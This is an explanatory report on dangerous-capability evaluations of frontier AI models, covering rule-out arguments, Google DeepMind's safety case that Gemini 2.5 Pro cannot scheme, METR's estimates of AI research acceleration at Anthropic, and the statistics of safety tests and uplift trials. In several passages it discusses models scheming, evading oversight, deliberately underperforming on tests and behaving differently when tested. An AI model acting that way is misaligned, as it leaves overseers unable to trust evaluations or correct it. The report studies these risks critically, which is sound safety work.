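Practical problems can also hide a model's ability. In the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise, teams reported significant operational trouble, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and the way the model used tools, and not necessarily to a lack of capability. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it left out two tasks because they needed internet access and raised security concerns. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case better prompts may not help.

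### What companies explain about their results

An outside reader can check a rule-out argument only if the developer spells it out. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to do this. He said they published scores that often looked strong, then concluded that the model was not dangerous without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 roughly matched or outperformed human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI still placed it below its High threshold and did not say what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman also criticized the companies for weak elicitation and for disclosing too little for outsiders to judge how much this affected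 the results.

The criticism is about reporting, and a conclusion can be right even if the published argument for it is poor. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details of biological tests private, but this doesn't explain why they can't publish a pass mark, which would tell an attacker very little.

Practice has changed since then, partly because the companies stopped making some of the claims. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry in August 2025, and Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as over its threshold for known weapons, so neither company has to prove that those models lack the ability. A comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also found that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included human baselines and thresholds for ruling a capability in or out. Meta mentioned weapons tests for Llama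 4 but did not disclose their scope or methods. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported any tests of autonomous AI research, and the comparison lists no dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. By that standard, the three companies Stein-Perlman criticised were the most open of the eight.

### Google DeepMind's case that its models could not scheme

The most explicit public rule-out argument is in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerns scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Showing that a model has no such goals is very hard, so Phuong and colleagues instead made a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming even if it had them.

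The argument has two parts. A misaligned model would need both stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to reason about itself and its circumstances. And Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. In symbols, with H for severe harm, S for stealth and W for situational awareness:

H → (S and W); not S or not W; therefore not H.

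This structure gives some protection against error, because the conclusion still holds if a model has one of the abilities but lacks the other. The team wrote five tests of stealth, covering the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of situational awareness. None of the frontier models it tested showed a concerning level of either ability. The team argued that a schemer under ordinary oversight would need top human-level stealth, because similar oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company.

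Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week each for three months trying to show that the argument failed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used a method from safety engineering to look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a conclusion. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and found it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. They also found serious problems with both parts.

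They objected to the first part mainly because people have caused enormous harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through a privileged channel, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

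These examples weaken the premise, but both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have got the same change approved. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Still, a saboteur who needs only one bad change to go through doesn't have to stay hidden afterwards, which is enough to cast doubt on the need for top human-level stealth. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had supported the premise with little more than an intuitive analogy. Models also work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically review.

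The second part rests on the tests. Barrett and colleagues graded how strongly the results supported two versions of each claim.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| Lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| Does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour these tasks measure | Moderate |
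| Lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on its claims about real use. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software around it, or how widely Google would use it. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by a company with about 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind also had not shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming on the tests. The reviewers also pointed out that a company wants its products to have some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness, so developers are steadily building abilities that would make the argument false. They wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

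Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a dangerous system. But from the safety case, Google DeepMind's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, they could not determine whether the case informed the model's release or was only exploratory research. If it was only research, many of the complaints about missing documents are too harsh, but the public then doesn't know what argument the company relied on. Google DeepMind did report the test results under its framework when it judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither of the framework's two levels for deceptive alignment.

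The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers regarded the gaps as typical of the field. They also doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision, because the claim is about what a model cannot do and the tests only show what it does on certain tasks.

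### When models pass the tests

The rule-out argument works only while models fail the test. Once a model passes, the developer has to find a harder task, and harder tasks are expensive to build. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR called measurements in that range unstable and stopped giving precise estimates for models that reach it.

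In June 2026 METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly on trend. Anthropic wrote in the system card that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers. The testing was consistent with that conclusion, but METR's task results would also have been consistent with a considerably stronger model.

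When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research capabilities. METR supplemented this with its own testing over ten business days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. As tests become less able to rule out dangerous capabilities, risk assessments have to rely more on judgement, and the people with the most information to judge from are inside the companies.

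### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The clearest case is AI research itself. If models sped it up enough, every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner than anyone had prepared for. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

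- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double that rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

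Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic warns against confusing them. In the example, if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27 (3³), which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly calculates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the current figure is nearer ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

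Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works in the other direction and reaches a slightly more optimistic estimate of the return on labour.

| Source | Speed of researchers' work | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, hypothetical | 4 times | 1.75 times |
| Cotra, at the start of a speed-up | 4 to 9 times | 2 times |
| Cotra, after months of faster progress | about 10 times | 2 times |

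Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Cotra estimates that doubling progress would require roughly that large a gain, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

Anthropic has used staff opinion as evidence before, in an April 2026 survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model. A follow-up aimed at the "yes" answers is likely to lower the total whether or not those answers are correct. The survey also doesn't match the threshold very well, since models could double the pace of progress without being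 able to replace any particular employee.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was that, in Anthropic's daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders.

A month later, METR objected to a similar argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and the report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including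 its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

### METR's estimate and the dispute over Mythos 5.2

By August, Anthropic was close to its early-warning threshold. In the public version of that month's risk report, it said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed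 that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

METR also investigated the pace of progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

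The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also points out that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with only the public models would therefore have seen less acceleration.

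Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that guess attributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to AI, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic's threshold requires AI to explain only a substantial part of the doubling.

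Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it lists what it had to leave out. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

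Four days after METR published this assessment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. The system card included a summary by METR, which considered the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR made these observations in September, before it finished the larger investigation. They are mostly evidence about whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, and they don't settle whether progress has doubled.

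Mowshowitz objected to the decision because METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On the published evidence, the objection to Anthropic's conclusion seems stronger than the conclusion. To rule out a doubling, the evidence would have to exclude a factor of two, and METR's interval runs up to 2.8. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The central estimate is below two, the comparison across all developers gives 1.4, and benchmarks may exaggerate progress on messier work, but these points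 show only that Anthropic might be below the threshold. The objection doesn't imply that Mythos 5.2 is a catastrophic risk. METR thought Anthropic's July models could have crossed the early-warning threshold while the risk from them remained low.

### OpenAI's case for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. Both are at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI relies on safeguards there and no longer has to rule that level out. OpenAI still has to argue that neither model is Critical for biology and chemistry or for AI self-improvement.

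OpenAI's framework sets the Critical level for biology at a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The card has a separate group of evaluations for this level, in addition to those for High. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several of the card's newer biology tests, which measure skills related to both parts of the definition:

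- Bio-Probe gives the model a hypothesis and asks for the probability that an experiment will support it, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent accurate and novel methods in computational biology.
- An exercise by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra can carry out alone, including modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms.

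These tests are closer to the threat than a virology quiz, and the model can't have memorised the unpublished results in Bio-Probe. But OpenAI calls Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory, and 21 results is a small sample. The link between these skills and a new weapon is also uncertain. An expert attacker might need only a few good ideas from the model, and could do the laboratory work without it.

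Outside testing supports part of OpenAI's case. SecureBio tested a variant of Astra with no biological safeguards, so refusals can't have hidden its abilities. It found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step up. This is good evidence that Astra is not much more capable in biology than its predecessors, but it supports the claim that Astra is below the Critical level only if those predecessors were safely below that level.

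EconoTimes reports that OpenAI placed Astra at High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. The card groups its main self-improvement evaluations under High and has no separate group for Critical. OpenAI also tracks its own version of the Epoch index (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such an index could reveal a sharp acceleration even after models have saturated individual tests.

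OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. Its framework defines Critical as either a superhuman AI researcher or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration but still be far below Critical under OpenAI's framework.

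## What a statistically insignificant difference shows

When a developer compares two models, or compares people who have access to a model with people who don't, the scores nearly always differ a little. Part of the difference is due to chance, because other prompts or volunteers would have produced slightly different scores. A statistically significant difference is one too large to attribute to chance, whereas in everyday use "significant" means large enough to matter. With enough data, a test will detect a difference far too small to harm anyone, but it can miss a disastrous one if there is too little data.

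Suppose 10 of 50 people (20%) succeed at a hazardous laboratory task without a model, and 15 of another 50 (30%) succeed with one.

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the model has no effect. Here it is about 0.25, so a model with no effect would produce such a difference about a quarter of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 25% chance that the model has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so this one is insignificant.

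A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The method for calculating it captures the true difference 95% of the time. In the example, the interval runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points. It includes zero, so the result is statistically insignificant. But it also includes an increase of 27 points, which would more than double the success rate, from 20% to 47%.

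Power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. If the model raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with 50 people per group has only about a one in five chance of producing a significant result. The trial would need about 290 people per group to reach 80% power, the usual target. A developer acting in good faith that runs small trials will therefore often find "no significant difference" even when its model is dangerous.

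### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

The best-known dispute over such a result concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

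Each participant worked alone on five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. The tasks covered the stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, the time people took or how difficult they found the tasks. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, which it treated as a level of concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that level on almost every task, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

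The dispute was about how OpenAI decided which differences were significant. If researchers run 20 tests for effects that don't exist, they should expect about one to produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested five measures separately for each of five tasks and two cohorts, which makes 50 tests. Correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

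The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people per group and a significance threshold of 0.05, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). With a threshold of 0.001, the effect has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction, because the study had one obvious question, which was whether a language model makes people more accurate. He seems right, since the correction suits a claim that GPT-4 helps with one particular task, but not the question of whether it helps at all.

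Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus took this to suggest that experts might be four times as likely to succeed with a model. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +28 percentage points, and he singled out this task after seeing the results. He also compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the task results weren't independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the better biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to score higher on every task.

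In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) pointed out that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants. Walsh also criticised the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with most of the right information could score about as badly as someone with none.

OpenAI did not present the result as proof of safety. It said that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects, and that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, although missing a real danger could do far more harm. It had kept the trial small partly for safety, since every participant learned more about biological threats. Its main finding, that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, is harder to defend, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't set an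 upper limit on the effect. Even a significant result would not have shown whether the uplift was dangerous, as OpenAI did not know how much extra information would pose a danger.

By June 2025, OpenAI had told reporters that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its High level for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). It then treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, as High. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it responded to that uncertainty with more protection.

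### When OpenAI calls two models comparable

Automated tests have an advantage over trials with people, because both models can answer the same prompts. McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired results, uses this by counting only the prompts on which one model succeeded and the other failed. If the models are equally safe, each of these changes is as likely to be for the better as for the worse.

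Suppose a developer runs 300 prompts on an old model and a new one. The new model fails on 9 that the old one handled safely, and handles 3 safely that the old one failed. In 12 fair coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 has a probability of about 0.15, so the change is not statistically significant. Yet the new model has 6 more failures, an increase of 2 percentage points. If the old model failed 12 times, the new one fails 18 times, which is 50% more. With four times as many prompts and the same proportions (36 new failures and 12 repaired ones), that probability would be about 0.0007, and the developer would have to report the same 2-point increase as highly significant.

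OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the exact version of this test to compare the model with GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI called the new model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, safe responses | GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses | Change in points | OpenAI's verdict |
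|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | −16.4 | Significant |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | −7.7 | Comparable |
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | −5.7 | Comparable |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | −5.1 | Significant |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5% | 81.0% | −3.5 | Comparable |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.7% | 95.7% | +3.0 | Comparable |

The 5.1-point fall on sexual content does not count as comparable, even though the larger 7.7-point fall on hate does. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had more prompts about sexual content, but it did not publish the number of prompts in each category.

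The extremism test had at most 88 prompts, assuming one response per prompt and the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The older model had no failures, so every change was a new failure. Six new failures would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant, so there can have been at most five. The new model failed on 5.7% of the prompts, and five failures are 5.7% of 88. With so few prompts, the new model could have become considerably worse without OpenAI finding a statistically significant difference.

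OpenAI considered more than these scores. The prompts are deliberately hard, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use, and a separate filter is meant to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users. On a test of whether the model encourages emotional reliance, the score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, a drop OpenAI called statistically insignificant. But OpenAI also looked at experiments with live users and saw no increase in undesirable responses. These experiments are better evidence than the insignificant p-value because they could have revealed a problem that the test was too small to detect.

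On a test of gender stereotypes, OpenAI inferred that the models did not differ meaningfully because their confidence intervals overlapped. This is a common mistake, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For example, if two independent scores are 10 ± 2 and 13 ± 2, the difference between them is 3 ± 2.8, which excludes zero. OpenAI was less strict about favorable results. It reported a 1.8-point gain on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, as an improvement without giving a significance test.

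OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) again uses "comparably" to mean no statistically significant difference, though it also reports a significant decline on a self-harm test. In September, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described a decline on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant. OpenAI later added to the card that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

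### Testing for non-inferiority

To show that a new model is not much worse, a developer needs a non-inferiority or equivalence test. An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equal unless the data show otherwise. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new model is worse by at least a set margin, and the developer has to show that it isn't. An equivalence test assumes a difference of at least the margin in either direction, so passing it also rules out a large improvement. With too little data, the developer is likely to fail either test.

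The developer checks whether the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in failures is below the margin. In the example with 300 prompts, failures rose by 2 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3.9 points. The new model would pass with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. With a margin of 1 point, the developer would need about 2,500 prompts for an 80% chance of passing if the models' true failure rates were equal and the outcome changed on 4% of prompts, as it did in the example.

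*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used an equivalence test to check whether models stay as safe when other software directs their work. Gringras set a margin of ±2 points before collecting any data, then analysed 60,112 responses from six models. One setup, in which a model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. That decline was statistically significant but small enough to pass the equivalence test. Another setup, which splits a question into parts before the model answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points and failed the test.

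Scores in some categories changed much more than the averages did. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A developer that tests only the average could therefore pass a model that has become much worse in one area, so it should decide beforehand which categories a model must pass separately.

The hardest part is choosing the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points either way. Four models' scores differed between the languages by up to 4.8 points, and the paper treats these differences as practically equivalent even though they were statistically detectable. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but in a safety test with enough prompts, a decline like the one OpenAI found on hate could count as equivalent.

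A safety margin should depend on how much extra harm is acceptable. In the earlier illustration, 0.5% of 200 attacks succeed each year. A margin of 2 points would allow a success rate of up to 2.5%, or five successful attacks a year instead of one. A margin of 0.1 points would limit the increase to 20%, but a trial would need about 61,500 attempts per group to give a model that adds nothing even an 80% chance of passing. Nobody can run a trial with that many people. Developers can only test strict margins on automated tasks, or on proxies where success is more common, and then have to argue that a small change in the proxy means a small change in harm.

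The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, as with a pass mark. *PRISM* (2026), a study of methods for steering models' internal activity, includes an equivalence test with a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. The paper labels that analysis exploratory and says no one had independently established 7 points as negligible.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. For the 300 prompts, this would be 3.9 points. If developers published that figure, readers could compare it with the increase they consider acceptable, though someone would still have to decide whether 3.9 points was safe enough. A pass also covers only one comparison, so a series of models could each pass even if the last differed greatly from the first.

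### When a test finds no failures

The failures that matter most are often so rare that a test finds none. Suppose a model has no failures in 1,000 trials. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so 0.3% is roughly the 95% upper confidence limit. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. The result is therefore compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true number may be far lower, but 1,000 trials can't establish that.

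Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would complete a test with no failures. The largest of the eight public tests Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
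| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. If a model fails once in 100 prompts on average, testing it on 299 prompts keeps the chance of missing the failure below 5%. Comparing two models takes many more prompts. A developer needs about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

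For rarer failures, Kaur recommends better attacks over more prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to give as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But the developer has to know how often the campaign breaks unsafe models, which means trying it on a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports this figure. The figure would also overstate the evidence if the new model recognised the test and behaved differently.

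All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. They aren't if a developer writes one dangerous request and turns it into 25 variants, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With 1,000 prompts in groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction gives

1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 294 effective trials

and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The correction is approximate. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, deals with the problem by repeatedly resampling whole families of prompts, keeping all translations and variants of a request together.

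Several answers to the same prompt aren't independent either. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts that led to a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give a much lower rate, but it would be a mistake because the 4 counts prompts and the 1,640 counts responses. Similarly, if a red-teamer tries a hundred attacks and adapts each one to the last answer, the hundred attacks count as one trial.

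### Guidance on statistics for model evaluations

Much of the recent guidance is about error bars that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula greatly understates the uncertainty of small tests, and advises against using it for fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model has no failures, the simplest version of the formula gives an error bar of zero width, however many prompts the test had.

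Small tests can't establish improvements either. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines OpenAI's claim that o1 gave fewer unsafe answers and needless refusals than earlier leading models. On the 250 prompts of XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, o1 got an estimated 232 right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.12. The paper accepts OpenAI's overall finding only because OpenAI also had larger internal datasets.

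Evaluators also have to decide which questions their results should apply to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for the test questions but not for the wider set, because the choice of test questions adds uncertainty. Safety claims usually concern the wider set, since users don't only enter prompts the developer has tested.

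*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing models on the same items and reporting a confidence interval for the difference. For OpenAI's hate category, such an interval would show how large a decline the test could not rule out. Researchers can also state the smallest difference they could reliably have detected. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to act on them, reports a smallest detectable difference of 10 to 13 points for about 252 trials per model and condition. It adds that its main test ignores the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario.

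Official guidance is less specific about what developers may conclude. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluation bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends power analysis to check whether a test has enough items, but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, along with red-teaming and uplift trials. It therefore doesn't address whether a developer can call two models comparable because the difference between them is "not statistically significant".

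Kaur's proposed reporting template would have developers publish, for each type of harm, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the upper confidence limit, the correlation between trials, and a minimum detectable effect chosen in advance. Developers already have most of these figures when they finish a test. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

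## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

A model can answer virology questions well without making anyone better at virology. To find out whether it helps people, developers and outside researchers run uplift trials, which are designed like drug trials. They randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use baseline tools, usually an internet search. Random assignment spreads differences in skill and effort across the groups by chance. If participants chose their own group, the most enthusiastic might all choose the model and do better whether or not it helped them.

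Both groups work on the same task, usually a written plan or a harmless laboratory procedure, which stands in for part of a threat model. Graders score the results without knowing who had the model, because a grader who expects the model to help may score its users more generously. The researchers choose the main outcome before they start, so they can't pick the most convenient result afterwards.

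Anthropic compares people who use the model with people who use the internet because the internet is the most accessible alternative. Few companies run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials with earlier models.

### Trials in which people write a plan

In a 2024 study, the US research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). The models dated from summer 2023. Even with the teams split evenly, a trial that small can reliably detect only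 effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, twice the minimum for OpenAI's 2024 trial, which had 25 people per group. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that Meta's trial for Llama 3 was text-based, like RAND's. Neither of these two trials could show whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

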